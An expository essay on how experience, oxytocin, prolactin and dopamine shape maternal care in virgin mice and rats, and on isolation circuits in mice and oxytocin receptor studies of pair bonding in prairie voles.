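An effect of rearing also doesn't mean that daughters learn to care by example. Rat pups are blind in their first week, when the differences in licking occur, so they can't watch their mothers. Stroking pups with a brush restores some of the care they later give, though a brush does not demonstrate mothering. Rats may instead inherit a way of adjusting how much they care, with the touch they receive in infancy setting the level. A rat raised by a low-licking mother still knows how to lick a pup, but she does it less often.

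## Practice, pup calls and watching others: what learning adds

Sensitisation, the slow onset of care in virgins kept with pups, needs neither the ovaries nor the pituitary gland, according to experiments going back to the 1930s that Jamieson and Kohl review. The pituitary supplies the blood with prolactin, so a surge in the usual hormones of motherhood cannot explain the change. Oxytocin is a possible exception, because the hypothalamus makes it and it can still act inside the brain without the pituitary.

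Virgin mice change faster than virgin rats. Glat, Gundacker and colleagues (2022), in *An accessory prefrontal cortex–thalamus circuit sculpts maternal behavior in virgin female mice*, timed how long ten virgins took to retrieve all the pups in a test. They averaged 402 seconds on the first day, 168 on the second and 73 on the third, close to the mothers' first-day time of about 67 seconds. The time the virgins spent licking pups and crouching over them rose from about 343 seconds in a 15-minute session to 634.

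The pups' age doesn't explain the improvement. They were two days older by the third test, but virgins that first met two-day-old pups were just as slow (397 seconds). Virgins retested three weeks later took about 98 seconds at the first attempt. Glat and colleagues call the acquired care "irrevocable". Three weeks is too short to establish that, but the virgins had clearly kept most of their improvement.

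A virgin female might get faster at retrieving pups because she recognises them sooner, wants them more, fears them less or handles them better. Even if she becomes as fast as a mother, she may not be as motivated. In *Wired for motherhood*, mothers picked up the first pup almost as soon as they sniffed it, whereas virgins with experience of pups still hesitated on the first day of testing.

Glat and colleagues found one sign that virgins rely more on the cortex at first. The anterior cingulate cortex, near the front of the brain, was more active in virgins on their first day with pups than on their third. Raising its activity with chemogenetics helped virgins begin to care for pups, and lowering it hindered them, but neither affected females that were already mothers.

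### How a pup's call comes to matter

A pup that strays from the nest makes ultrasonic distress calls. Recorded calls alone draw a mother towards a loudspeaker, according to *Maternal experience alters brain-wide representation of infant cries*. Most virgins that have never met pups ignore the calls or find them unpleasant.

Marlin, Mitre and colleagues (2015), in *Oxytocin enables maternal behaviour by balancing cortical inhibition*, housed virgins with a mother and her litter. They gave some of the virgins oxytocin and others a salt solution, then tested whether they would fetch a stray pup. Within 12 hours, 20 of the 36 virgins given oxytocin had retrieved a pup at least once, compared with 6 of the 27 given salt solution. Oxytocin also helped virgins that met pups only during tests, though more slowly. After six days, 9 of 19 had retrieved a pup, compared with 2 of 16 controls.

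Part of this effect depends on the left auditory cortex. When the team silenced it with a drug, experienced females' retrieval success fell from 97 to 49 per cent. Silencing the right side had little effect, but only five animals had that treatment. After the team put oxytocin directly into the left side, 12 of 16 inexperienced virgins retrieved pups within 12 hours of joining a mother and litter, compared with 3 of 11 controls.

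Oxytocin seems to matter mostly while a female is learning. Blocking the oxytocin receptors in the left auditory cortex did not stop any experienced female from retrieving pups. Success fell from 96 to 80 per cent with one of the two drugs, but this could have been chance in a group of eight. Jamieson and Kohl report a similar pattern in mice that lack oxytocin or its receptor from birth, which are slow to start caring for pups but have only subtle deficits once they have started.

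Marlin and colleagues then played pup calls to anaesthetised females and recorded from single neurons in the left auditory cortex. In mothers and experienced virgins, the neurons fired reliably and at much the same moments each time a call was played. The neurons of inexperienced virgins barely responded. All three groups responded similarly to pure tones, so experience had not simply made the cortex more sensitive to sound in general.

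The females differed in how closely the excitatory inputs that push a neuron to fire matched the inhibitory inputs that hold it back. Calls produced about the same amount of each in all the females. But in experienced females, the calls that produced the most excitation also tended to produce the most inhibition (a correlation of 0.67 in mothers and 0.62 in experienced virgins), and the two rose and fell together. In inexperienced virgins they were unrelated (−0.13). A neuron can fire at precise moments when inhibition closely follows excitation, but if the two are out of step, inhibition may cancel the excitation before the neuron fires.

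The team could produce much of this change artificially. They played calls to inexperienced virgins for three to five minutes while applying oxytocin to the auditory cortex, or while using light to release the animals' own oxytocin there. The neurons changed in three stages:

1. Within about a minute, inhibition weakened, which made it easier for a call to trigger firing.
2. Over the next several minutes, excitation grew stronger.
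3. Over the next hour or more, inhibition recovered and came to match the new pattern of excitation, and the neurons began to fire at consistent moments.

Neurons that release oxytocin also release other chemicals, so stimulating them with light cannot show that oxytocin alone causes an effect. In *Optopharmacological tools for precise spatiotemporal control of oxytocin signaling*, Ahmed, Liu and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by using a form of oxytocin that stays inactive until it is exposed to ultraviolet light. Activating it in living mice also brought on maternal behaviour sooner.

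### What a virgin's brain already responds to

The auditory cortex of a virgin mouse with no experience of pups is already somewhat sensitive to their calls. Pups call in bouts, and the gap between calls varies. Schiavo and colleagues (2020), in *Innate sensitivity and plastic mechanisms in auditory cortex for reliable maternal behavior*, asked how much of the response to this rhythm depends on experience. Miehl, Song and colleagues, who set out to explain the mechanism, write that in inexperienced mice, excitatory neurons already respond best to a particular gap, while inhibitory neurons respond to a broad range of gaps. In experienced mice, both types prefer the same gaps.

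Inexperienced virgin females respond best to the gap between calls that pups use most often. Living with a mother and litter leads them to respond also to pups that call faster or slower than usual. When Schiavo and colleagues played artificial calls with altered timing during this period, the mice's neurons and behaviour both shifted to match it.

This is strong evidence of learning in the narrow sense, because the change reflected what the mice had heard, and a rise in oxytocin contains no information about an unusual rhythm. The learning built on some sensitivity to ordinary pup calls that the females had before they had ever cared for pups. They may have picked up some of that sensitivity in infancy, when they heard their siblings call.

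### What a virgin gains from living with a mother

The virgins in these experiments lived with a mother as well as her pups, and the mother's presence leads them to start retrieving pups earlier. Carcea, López Caraballo and colleagues (2021), in *Oxytocin neurons enable social transmission of maternal behaviour*, filmed cages continuously for four days while recording from neurons in the virgins' brains. The 14 virgins housed with a mother and litter began to retrieve reliably on the second day, sooner than the ten housed with pups alone.

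When a virgin left the nest, the mother often chased or escorted her back, which Carcea and colleagues had not expected. They call this shepherding. It happened hundreds of times while the animals lived together, but rarely when there were no pups in the cage, so the mother was probably not just chasing a rival. Virgins shepherded more on the first day also retrieved pups more at the end of that day (a correlation of 0.75). The correlation alone can't show that shepherding caused the retrieval, since a mother might shepherd a virgin more if the virgin is already calm around pups.

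The team recorded from the paraventricular nucleus, a part of the hypothalamus that contains many oxytocin neurons. Neurons there, including identified oxytocin neurons, became more active when a mother shepherded the virgin or when the virgin first entered the nest. They responded less to an empty nest, to pup calls alone, or to the virgin chasing the mother. When the team silenced the oxytocin neurons with chemogenetics during the first days together, virgins took longer to start retrieving pups. Silencing the same neurons in virgins that had already started retrieving made little difference, which fits the earlier evidence that oxytocin matters most during learning.

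About once every two hours, a mother dropped a pup and picked it up again, sometimes close to the virgin. Neurons in the virgin's paraventricular nucleus responded, although she took no part. The team then tested whether watching was enough for virgins to learn to retrieve pups. Virgins that did not live with a mother watched one retrieve pups ten times a day for four days. About half an hour after each session, the experimenters gave the virgins pups to retrieve themselves.

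| Conditions during the mother's 40 retrievals | Virgins that began to retrieve |
|---|---|
| No barrier | 11 of 15 |
| Transparent barrier | 12 of 19 |
| Opaque barrier | 2 of 18 |
| Transparent barrier, virgins without oxytocin receptors | 3 of 10 |

Virgins behind the transparent barrier learned without touching the mother, so physical contact was not the cause. Most virgins behind the opaque barrier did not learn, even though the test sessions gave them repeated chances to practise, so seeing something mattered. Oxytocin in the left auditory cortex mattered too. When the team blocked oxytocin receptors there before each session behind the transparent barrier, only 2 of 10 virgins learned to retrieve, compared with 7 of 9 given salt solution.

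### Did the virgins copy the mother?

In some of the recordings, several neurons that fired when a virgin watched a retrieval also fired when she later carried a pup herself. Carcea and colleagues compare them to mirror neurons, cells in other parts of the brain that respond both to an action and to the sight of it. This overlap suggests that the virgins learned to retrieve by copying what they saw, but it does not prove it.

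Two other findings make copying less likely, the first from the same paper. The team traced a pathway to the oxytocin neurons from the superior colliculus, a midbrain region that processes vision, and used light to stimulate it in virgins behind the opaque barrier. Four of five began to retrieve, compared with one of six controls. The groups were small, but the stimulation didn't show the virgins a mother carrying a pup, so they can't have needed to see one.

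Jamieson and Kohl also describe a 2026 preprint by Quinones-Laracuente, *A collicular-hypothalamic pathway for social visual awareness*, in which mice became more parental after watching videos of other adult mice that were not caring for pups. The effect involved the same pathway from the superior colliculus to oxytocin neurons. Jamieson and Kohl suggest that the sight of other mice may be arousing enough to activate an existing capacity for care.

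A simpler account of the barrier experiment combines these findings with the work on the auditory cortex. A pup is usually calling when a mother retrieves it. If the sight of the mother activates the virgin's oxytocin neurons, the virgin hears the call while her auditory cortex is receiving oxytocin, much as when Marlin and colleagues paired the two artificially. Carcea and colleagues found that the auditory cortex responded more strongly to calls when neurons in the paraventricular nucleus were more active, even before the virgin had begun to retrieve. On this account, watching a mother helps a virgin learn that a call matters, and the virgin does not need to learn how to pick up a pup.

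"Social transmission" is still a fair name for this, because virgins start to care sooner when an experienced female is present, but it is much weaker than human teaching or imitation. The videos also raise a problem for the account, because it is unclear what a mouse could learn about pup calls from a film of adults. Arousal alone may be enough to start some virgins caring, and the calls may become more important as the virgins continue to care for pups.

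### Dopamine and the reward for reaching a pup

A female that recognises a pup's call goes to the pup faster with practice. In *A reinforcement learning algorithm shapes maternal care in mice*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2022) proposed that this improvement works like learning to get food. Many theories of learning use the reward prediction error, which is the reward an animal receives minus the reward it expected. After a positive error, the animal expects more reward and is more inclined to repeat what it did. Dopamine neurons in the VTA seem to signal this error.

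An invented example shows how the learning works. Suppose that contact with a pup is worth 1, a virgin begins by expecting 0, and each contact moves her expectation halfway towards what she received (a learning rate of 0.5). Then:

error = reward − expected reward

new expectation = old expectation + 0.5 × error

| Contact | Expected reward | Error | New expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
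| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

The error shrinks as the expectation grows, even though each pup is equally rewarding. If the fourth pup were missing, the error would be −0.875. If an experimenter blocked the error signal at every contact, the expectation would stay at 0 and the virgin would learn nothing, however many pups she touched.

Xie and colleagues looked for these patterns by recording from dopamine neurons in the VTA of virgin mice as they learned to retrieve. Activity rose when a female touched a pup and peaked just after she lifted it. On the first day, the response was about as large as that to an unexpected treat. It fell over the following days in females that lived with a mother and litter, and these females also retrieved faster and more reliably.

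Living with pups all day could have caused this fall, so the team compared two groups that met pups only in tests. Seven females with five trials a day kept a strong dopamine response and retrieved less well. Three females with about 24 trials a day showed the same fall as females living with a litter. The amount of practice seems to matter more than the housing, though three animals is a very small sample.

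The details also fit a prediction error better than a general loss of interest in pups. A large dopamine response on one trial tended to precede a faster approach on the next. In another experiment, a door opened on a chamber that sometimes contained a pup. With training, the response to the pup shrank and the response to the opening door grew, as a prediction error should once the door predicts a pup. Tones also signalled whether the chamber would contain a pup, and the team occasionally made them misleading. An unexpected pup produced a larger response than an expected one, and an unexpectedly empty chamber produced a small dip. Contrary to this account, most females barely responded to the tones themselves, even though the tones came before the door opened and were right more than 90 per cent of the time.

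To test whether the signal matters for learning, Xie and colleagues used light to inhibit the dopamine neurons whenever a virgin's snout came close to a pup. They did this on every other trial, 20 trials a day for four days. The inhibited females took much longer than controls to return pups to the nest, and needed more trials to reach the same performance. Most of the delay was in setting off towards a pup. Once they reached it, they picked it up about as quickly as controls did.

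The inhibited females were equally slow whether the light was on or off during a trial. If the light had made them clumsy or briefly indifferent to pups, they should have been faster without it, so they were probably slow because of what had happened on earlier trials. In the invented example, blocking every other error would double the number of contacts needed to reach an expectation of 0.875, from three to six. The real females also learned slowly rather than not at all.

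The light may also have made contact with a pup disappointing, as well as removing a signal that it was good, because suddenly inhibiting dopamine neurons resembles the dip in their activity that follows a missing reward. Either way, the females' later behaviour depended on the dopamine signal at contact. It is less clear that virgins would learn nothing without that signal, since these females had normal dopamine activity on half their trials.

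### Where the reward comes from

By the same arithmetic, if contact with a pup is worth 0 to a virgin that expects 0, every error is 0 and her expectation never changes. Practice can teach her where, when and how to get a reward only if something about a pup is already rewarding. The published version of the study, *A dopaminergic reward prediction error signal shapes maternal behavior in mice*, concludes that social contact is itself the "primary reward", meaning that its value does not come from predicting something else, such as food.

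The large dopamine response on the first day supports this conclusion, because the virgins had not yet had a chance to learn that pups were worth reaching. But dopamine neurons can respond to new things as well as good ones, and a pup was new to these females. The females might also have learned to like contact with small mice in infancy, when they huddled with their siblings. Neither possibility easily explains the whole pattern, particularly the dip when a pup was missing, but the experiment did not rule out an effect of this early experience.

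Jamieson and Kohl still regard how pups become rewarding as an open question. In a long-standing model, the MPOA allows the sight, smell or touch of a pup to activate the VTA and the nucleus accumbens. The stimulation experiments partly support this model, because switching on the fibres from galanin neurons to the VTA made virgins work harder to reach pups. If the model is right, an inherited circuit for care helps to supply the reward, and the dopamine system uses that reward to improve the animal's behaviour.

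The learning rule may be inherited too. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which stimulating certain neurons in the nucleus accumbens produced a burst of activity in dopamine neurons and then, after a delay, inhibited them. This sequence roughly subtracts what has just happened from what is happening now, which is the kind of calculation a prediction error requires. The wiring isn't specific to pups, so a mouse that learns to retrieve them may be applying a general learning method to a much more specific reward.

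### Does exposure teach, or only release?

A sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that exposure teaches a virgin to care. Young mice care for pups at 15 days old without practice, and males do so after losing their vomeronasal organ. Perhaps virgin females are also fully capable of maternal care, and time with pups only removes whatever was suppressing it. Jamieson and Kohl themselves write that social experience can recruit "latent caregiving circuits". Similarly, *Contrast Enhancement without Transient Map Expansion for Species-Specific Vocalizations*, a study of the auditory cortex, suggests that a mother's hormones may simply unlock a circuit already tuned to pup calls.

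The way researchers choose their animals strengthens this objection. Marlin and colleagues tested virgins before the experiment and excluded the roughly 30 per cent that retrieved or mauled a pup. That made sense for studying how retrieval begins, but the results describe only females that did not retrieve at first. Because some of the excluded mice retrieved without having to learn, such experiments do not show that virgin mice in general must learn to retrieve.

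The sceptic is probably right about the act of retrieving, since none of the experiments shows a virgin learning the movement. Females with inhibited dopamine neurons picked up pups about as fast as controls once they reached them, and some virgins began to retrieve without having seen any retrieval. The sceptic also seems right that the attraction of contact comes first, because the dopamine experiments are hard to explain otherwise.

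The objection fails for pup calls and for speed. Unlocking a finished circuit would not tune it to the timing of artificial calls that no pup makes, and it would not explain why a female's dopamine response moved from the pup to a door that happened to open before she could reach a pup. In both cases, the animal's brain acquired information about its surroundings that no genome could have supplied. *Hearing Vocalizations during First Social Experience with Pups Increase Bdnf Transcription* uses the phrase "open genetic programs" for behaviour of this kind, which an animal inherits and experience then refines.

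Loss of aversion is the hardest change to classify, and for virgin rats it may be the most important. Jamieson and Kohl report that sensitisation weakens two pathways linked to aversion. One runs from the central amygdala to the locus coeruleus, a brainstem region involved in arousal, and the other from the BNST to the lateral habenula, where neurons respond to the unpleasantness of pup distress calls. Researchers could test sensitised rats with other unfamiliar animals and objects to tell whether the rats have learned that pups are harmless or have only become less fearful in general. If the rats were calm with pups but still wary of the other animals and objects, they would have learned something about pups.

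Nearly all this evidence concerns retrieval, which is easy to count and divide into trials. Day and Shea (2025) point out in *Dopamine dynamics underlying maternal motivation and reward* that maternal care also includes long periods of stillness, when a female nurses her pups or crouches over them. Glat and colleagues saw virgins spend more time on other kinds of care as the days passed, but none of these experiments tested whether a dopamine signal at contact teaches a mouse to stay on the nest.

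## Social reward and pair bonds: why company is worth seeking

Rats aren born without knowing how to press a lever, so a rat that learns to press one for pups must already want the pups or find them rewarding once they arrive. In an experiment William Wilsoncroft reported in 1969, each press sent a pup down a chute, and mother rats kept pressing and carrying pups to the nest through hundreds of deliveries. Unlike a retrieval test, this test separates wanting a pup from knowing what to do with one.

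Whether mother rats prefer pups or cocaine depends on how recently they gave birth. In 2001, Brandi Mattson, Joan Morrell and their colleagues let mothers choose between a chamber where they had spent time with pups and one where they had received cocaine. Neither pups nor cocaine was present during the test. About a week after giving birth, most mothers preferred the chamber they associated with pups. By day 16, when pups are nearing weaning, most preferred the one they associated with cocaine.

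Virgin mice climbed a barrier to reach pups when Kohl and colleagues stimulated the fibres from galanin neurons to the VTA. These mice had no milk, so the relief that suckling brings from milk pressure can't be the whole explanation of why females seek pups, though it might be part of why a nursing mother does.

### From the preoptic area to dopamine

That experiment left it unclear how much the galanin neurons that project to the VTA contribute in an ordinary mother, because these neurons were hardly active while mice cared for pups naturally. Clarkson and colleagues (2026), in *A prolactin-receptive neural circuit drives maternal interactions with pups in mice*, found a better candidate by looking for a different marker, the prolactin receptor. Some MPOA neurons that project to the VTA carry this receptor, and they become active specifically when a female interacts with pups.

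Activating this pathway made virgin females interact with pups more and released dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. Inhibiting it blocked the dopamine release that pups normally cause. When prolactin could not act on these neurons, females no longer showed the usual increase in contact with pups after giving birth. Prolactin therefore seems to strengthen a link between pups and reward that virgins already have.

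Many MPOA neurons inhibit the cells they contact, so the MPOA probably raises dopamine indirectly. MPOA neurons with the oestrogen receptor strongly inhibit VTA cells that do not make dopamine. If those VTA cells normally inhibit the dopamine neurons, suppressing them would let the dopamine neurons fire more.

Prolactin also matters outside the pathway to the VTA. In an earlier experiment described by Neuroscience News, Rosemary Brown and her colleagues deleted the prolactin receptor from all MPOA neurons in adult female mice, and every mother abandoned her pups. Deleting it from narrower groups of cells had only subtle effects on care, so a mother that loses one prolactin-sensitive route can apparently rely on others.

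Oxytocin acts at the far end of the pathway. *Oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens shell* (Witchey, Haupt and Caldwell, 2024) builds on the finding that 67 per cent of mouse mothers without any oxytocin receptors abandon their pups, compared with 20 per cent of normal mothers. Mutant mothers that do start caring for their pups do it as well as others. To find out where in the brain the receptor matters, the team used a virus to delete it from the outer part, or shell, of the accumbens in eight females before they mated, and gave another eight a control injection. They tested care only in mothers that had not abandoned their litters, which left all eight controls but only two of the females with the deletion. Deleting the receptor from part of the thalamus did not stop mothers from starting to care for their pups.

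The groups were small, but the result fits the idea that oxytocin helps change pups from unpleasant to attractive when a female gives birth. Virgins may become attracted to pups in another way. In the same set of experiments, virgin females that lacked oxytocin receptors throughout the front of the brain retrieved pups faster on the first day than normal virgins did. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that few virgins without oxytocin receptors learned to retrieve by watching a mother. The tests differed, and Witchey and colleagues note that earlier results on such virgins already conflicted.

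### A circuit for missing company

Adult mice also want the company of other adults. Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, separated adult sisters that had lived together, kept them alone for up to five days and then reunited them for ten minutes. Mice that had been alone longer spent more time in contact when reunited. This effect stopped growing after about five days alone, and an hour together was enough to end it. Isolated mice did not become more interested in objects or more anxious on standard tests, so the change was specific to company.

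The team then recorded from neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus, which lies within the MPOA. One group was active while a mouse was alone and fell silent almost as soon as her sister returned. Another was silent during isolation and became active at the reunion. The same pattern did not appear in response to food, a pup, a castrated male, a strange female or being held up by the tail.

To control the two groups of neurons separately, Liu and colleagues used mice in which a drug injection makes recently active neurons receptive to a new gene. Injecting the drug during isolation let them put a light-sensitive protein into the isolation neurons, and injecting it during a reunion let them put the protein into the reunion neurons.

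| | Isolation neurons | Reunion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Switching them on in mice living in a group | More social contact | No change in social contact |
| Switching them on in isolated mice | Not the main test | Less contact at reunion |
| Does the mouse like the stimulation? | No, she avoids the chamber where it happens | Yes, she prefers that chamber |
| Silencing them | Less contact at reunion | No increase in contact |

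Stimulating the isolation neurons before a meeting, but not during it, also increased contact between the mice. Longer stimulation had a larger effect, as if the mouse had been alone for longer. This is good evidence that the neurons help create the need for company and don't just trigger the movements of approach.

Separate output pathways produce different effects of isolation. Stimulating the fibres to the lateral habenula made mice avoid the place where they had been stimulated, but didn't make them more sociable. Stimulating the fibres to an area that controls appetite reduced eating without seeming unpleasant. Isolation also activated oxytocin neurons, and silencing those neurons during isolation reduced the later rebound in social behaviour.

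The reunion neurons inhibit the isolation neurons directly, which explains how company can relieve the need so quickly. They also send many fibres to the VTA, and dopamine rose in the accumbens when the mice met. Puzzlingly, a drug that boosted dopamine in the accumbens increased contact, whereas stimulating the reunion neurons reduced it. Eating may be the right comparison, since food is rewarding and also brings the meal to an end, but the experiments do not show how the two effects combine during a meeting.

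### Why touch was required

Mice can detect each other through several senses, and the team ruled out most of them as the one that satisfies the need for company. Blind mice had as large a rebound as sighted mice of the same strain. Mice that could hear and smell their sisters through holes in a divider for three days behaved at reunion as though they had been alone. Mice without working vomeronasal signals, which strongly affect how males treat pups, also had a normal rebound and became satisfied at the normal rate.

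By contrast, a drug that dulls touch-sensitive nerves in the skin made the rebound last longer, so the mice needed more time together. Mice born without certain touch neurons had a smaller rebound, perhaps because they never properly registered the loss of contact.

To test touch without a companion, Liu and colleagues offered isolated mice two tunnels, one lined with soft cloth and one bare. The isolated mice preferred the cloth tunnel, while mice living in groups did not. After 30 trips through the cloth tunnel, isolated mice sought less contact with their sisters, but 30 trips through the bare tunnel made no difference. Crossing the cloth tunnel inhibited more than 90 per cent of the isolation neurons that the team recorded and excited about 35 per cent of the reunion neurons.

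The circuit thus responds to gentle contact on the skin, which in a mouse's normal life nearly always comes from another mouse, though a cloth can partly substitute. This signal would be enough to keep mice together in a nest, although it doesn't identify their companions. One strain, C57BL/6J, had a weaker rebound and no preference for the cloth, so the importance of touch may vary even among laboratory mice.

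### How far the comparison with hunger goes

Hunger depends on a similar pair of populations of neurons in the hypothalamus, one that promotes eating and one associated with fullness. The longer a mouse goes without food or company, the stronger its response afterwards, and getting what it lacked reduces that response. Hunger and loneliness are also both unpleasant states that a mouse will work to end. Liu and colleagues think evolution may have used the same arrangement for several basic needs, including thirst and sleep.

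Hunger depends largely on signals about the body's energy supply, whereas the need for company depends on touch. A mouse can live for months alone but not without food. The two needs can also conflict. Isolated mice lost weight, which fits the finding that isolation neurons suppress appetite.

Mice may not need to learn that company is rewarding, just as they don't need to be taught that food relieves hunger. But the mice in these experiments had huddled with siblings since birth, so touch could have gained some of its value then. The rebound was strong in FVB mice, moderate in three other strains and weak in two, which suggests an inherited contribution. However, mothers of different strains may also treat their pups differently, and only a fostering experiment could separate the effects of inheritance and mothering.

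Other neurons in the same part of the brain promote contact instead of ending it. In *Short-term social isolation acts on hypothalamic neurons to promote social behavior*, Zhao, Chae and colleagues (2025) isolated female mice for three days and then introduced an unfamiliar female. The isolated mice investigated the visitor more than group-housed females did, and 11 of 13 mounted her, compared with none of the 12 group-housed females. Silencing the preoptic neurons that had been active in such meetings reduced investigation, calling and mounting, but killing the same kind of neuron reduced only mounting. The rest of the brain may have adjusted to the loss, as with the rats that recovered their lever press after a permanent lesion without relearning it.

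Zhao and colleagues labelled neurons that were active when a mouse was with a stranger, and stimulating them increased contact. Liu and colleagues labelled neurons that were active when a mouse was with a sister, and stimulating them reduced contact. The difference in labelling could explain the opposite results. Neither experiment tested whether a mouse wants one particular companion. Researchers usually study that question in prairie voles.

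### The partner preference test

Biologists trapping wild prairie voles kept catching the same male and female together, whereas they usually caught the closely related montane and meadow voles alone. Such pairing is rare in mammals. *Rethinking the Architecture of Attachment* (Berendzen and Manoli, 2022) estimates that roughly 4 to 9 per cent of mammal species are socially monogamous. Social monogamy does not imply sexual exclusivity, and paired prairie voles sometimes mate with others.

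Experimenters study this behaviour in the laboratory with the partner preference test. They house a male and a female together for hours or days, then tether the partner at one end of a three-part enclosure and a stranger of the partner's sex at the other. The test vole can move freely, typically for three hours, and the experimenters mainly measure how long it huddles against each of the other two. Bonded voles also tend to attack strangers, including potential mates.

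Researchers often turn the huddling times into an index:

preference = (time with partner − time with stranger) ÷ (time with partner + time with stranger)

A vole that huddles only with its partner scores 1, and one that huddles only with the stranger scores −1. A hypothetical vole that huddles for 90 minutes with its partner and 30 with the stranger scores 60 ÷ 120, or 0.5. Because the index is a ratio, a vole that huddled for only four minutes in total could get the same score, so the raw times matter as well.

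Six hours together is usually enough for female voles to form a preference, while males tend to need longer. Mating speeds up the process. Some laboratories have found a preference after a single hour.

### What drugs showed about bonding

For about 30 years, most of the evidence on how bonds form came from experiments with drugs, and it pointed to three chemical signals. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* (Nuccio, Grippo and Singh, 2026) summarises this evidence. Infusing oxytocin into the brains of females without ovaries gave them a preference for a partner, and adding a drug that blocks oxytocin prevented it. In males, blocking a vasopressin receptor called V1a before mating prevented both partner preference and attacks on strangers.

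In the nucleus accumbens, dopamine promotes bonding when it acts on the D2 family of receptors and prevents bonding when it acts on the D1 family. So the dopamine released by being with a mate is not enough on its own to form a bond.

Caring for young and bonding with a mate depend on partly separate mechanisms, even in a species whose males do both. Reducing the number of V1a receptors in the ventral pallidum, which receives input from the accumbens, weakened these males' preference for their partners but did not change how they cared for unfamiliar pups.

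Comparisons between species seemed to support oxytocin's role in pair bonding. According to *Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals*, prairie voles have more oxytocin receptors than montane voles in brain areas tied to reward, including the nucleus accumbens. In montane voles, the receptors are concentrated in areas more closely tied to controlling sexual behaviour. Oxytocin released during mating would therefore act much more strongly on the reward system in prairie voles than in montane voles.

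Two species differ in many ways, so this pattern alone cannot show that receptors cause bonding. In 2004, Miranda Lim, Larry Young and their colleagues tested this more directly by using a virus to add V1a receptors to the ventral pallidum of male meadow voles, which do not normally form pair bonds. The treated males spent more time huddling with their partners than with strangers. Meadow voles evidently already have much of what they need to form a partner preference, just as virgin male mice already have much of what they need to care for pups.

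### Voles that bonded without the oxytocin receptor

In *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested whether the receptor was as indispensable as earlier work had suggested. They used the gene-editing method CRISPR to disable the receptor's gene, producing three lines of voles, each with a different mutation. They confirmed that a molecule that normally binds to the receptor no longer did so in these voles' brains.

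The team housed each mutant for a week with an unfamiliar, unrelated vole of the opposite sex, then gave it the partner preference test. Males and females of all three lines huddled more with their partners than with strangers. The team tested at least 21 mutants of each sex in two of the lines and eight of each sex in the third. Most mutants also attacked strangers more than partners, as normal voles do, but the males of one line did not.

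The mutants were also attentive parents, spending about as much time in the nest and in contact with their pups as normal voles did in the first days after a birth. But mutant mothers raised fewer pups to weaning, and the survivors weighed less. Berendzen and colleagues suspect that the mothers released too little milk, since oxytocin triggers its release. Mouse mothers without the receptor release no milk, so their litters die unless another female nurses them.

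In *But What Behavior?*, the neuroscientist Robert Froemke (2026) says he thinks people have read too much into the result. He points out that only about half of the mutant mothers' litters survived, and that more of the mutant mothers died. He also argues that a few hours of huddling is a limited measure of something as complicated as a bond, so the experiment did not show that bonding can occur without the receptor.

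Froemke is right that the partner preference test captures only part of what a wild pair does together over a lifetime. But the same test supplied most of the earlier evidence that bonding needed oxytocin. Anyone who accepts the test as evidence that a drug blocks bonding should also accept it as evidence that a mutation does not. The pup deaths are a serious consequence of losing the receptor, though the present evidence links them more to the mothers' milk than to their motivation.

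### Why drugs and mutations disagree

Three explanations could reconcile the mutants with three decades of drug experiments, and more than one may be true.

The earlier drugs aimed at oxytocin's receptor may also have interfered with vasopressin, because the two molecules are similar and each can act on the other's receptors. Ryabinin, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Oxytocin Receptor Agonism on Acquisition and Expression of Pair Bonding*, tested a newer drug, LIT-001, which activates the oxytocin receptor much more selectively. Male voles that received it before four hours with a female were more likely to form a preference for her. Activating the oxytocin receptor can therefore promote bonding in ordinary voles, and effects on other receptors are unlikely to explain all the earlier results.

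The same drug had the opposite effect when males received it after the four hours, just before the test. They no longer clearly preferred their partner. Ryabinin and colleagues suggest that activity at the receptor normally signals that a companion is present, so a male with the drug in his brain may have less reason to seek his partner out. The effect depends on whether the bond is forming or already exists, so it is too simple to say that oxytocin promotes bonding.

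A second possibility is that the mutants compensated as they developed. A drug blocks the receptor in an adult brain that developed with it, whereas a mutant's brain can adjust to the receptor's absence throughout development. Berendzen and Manoli give an example from zebrafish. Reducing the activity of one gene severely damages blood vessels, but fish that lack the gene from the start look almost normal because other genes become more active and make up for it.

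Berendzen and colleagues looked for signs of compensation in their voles and found no increase in oxytocin or vasopressin. They saw no difference in vasopressin receptors either, but checked only a few animals. They could easily have missed subtler compensation. The best test would be to remove the oxytocin receptor from adults, and something close to that is now possible. Loth, Mesch and colleagues (2025), in *Lentiviral CRISPRa/i in the adult prairie vole brain*, cut the activity of the receptor's gene in the accumbens of adult voles by 87 per cent without damaging the DNA. They did not test whether the voles still bonded. If adults treated this way failed to bond after a week, compensation would become the leading explanation.

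Earlier experiments already give some support for that, since using viruses to reduce the receptor in the accumbens of female voles disrupted bonding. The comparison is imperfect because a partial loss in one region may unbalance a circuit in a way that a complete loss throughout the brain does not.

The third explanation is redundancy, meaning that normal voles already have two or more ways to form a bond. Unlike compensation, this would be true of every vole, not just mutants. The obvious candidate for a second route is vasopressin's V1a receptor, particularly as oxytocin can act on it. Disabling both this receptor and the oxytocin receptor would test the idea. If redundancy is right, voles lacking both receptors should fail to bond, while those lacking only one should still bond, perhaps more slowly.

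### Slower and less reliable bonds

A follow-up from the same laboratory, which Froemke describes, suggests that the receptor makes bonding faster or more dependable. Normal voles preferred their partner after six hours together, while mutants did not do so at six hours but did after five days.

The newest experiment, reported in *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding* (Long, Hoglen and colleagues, 2026), also tested females after six hours, but this time the mutants preferred their partners as strongly as normal females did. Among males tested after five days, all ten normal animals preferred their partner, but only five of nine mutants clearly did, and three of the other four strongly preferred the stranger.

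It isn't clear why the two experiments disagree about females. The samples were modest, with ten mutant females in the second experiment, and the voles in that experiment had also had surgery to implant an optical fibre. The mixed result in males is easier to reconcile with the original report, because an average can show a preference for the partner even if a minority of animals lack one, and because Berendzen and colleagues gave their voles two more days together.

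The oxytocin receptor seems to matter for friendships as well. Prairie voles form selective relationships with companions of their own sex, and Black, Komatsu and colleagues, in *Oxytocin receptor absence reduces selectivity in peer relationships*, found that voles without the receptor were less choosy about whom they spent time with. These voles are still sociable, but they may be slower or less consistent in favouring one companion.

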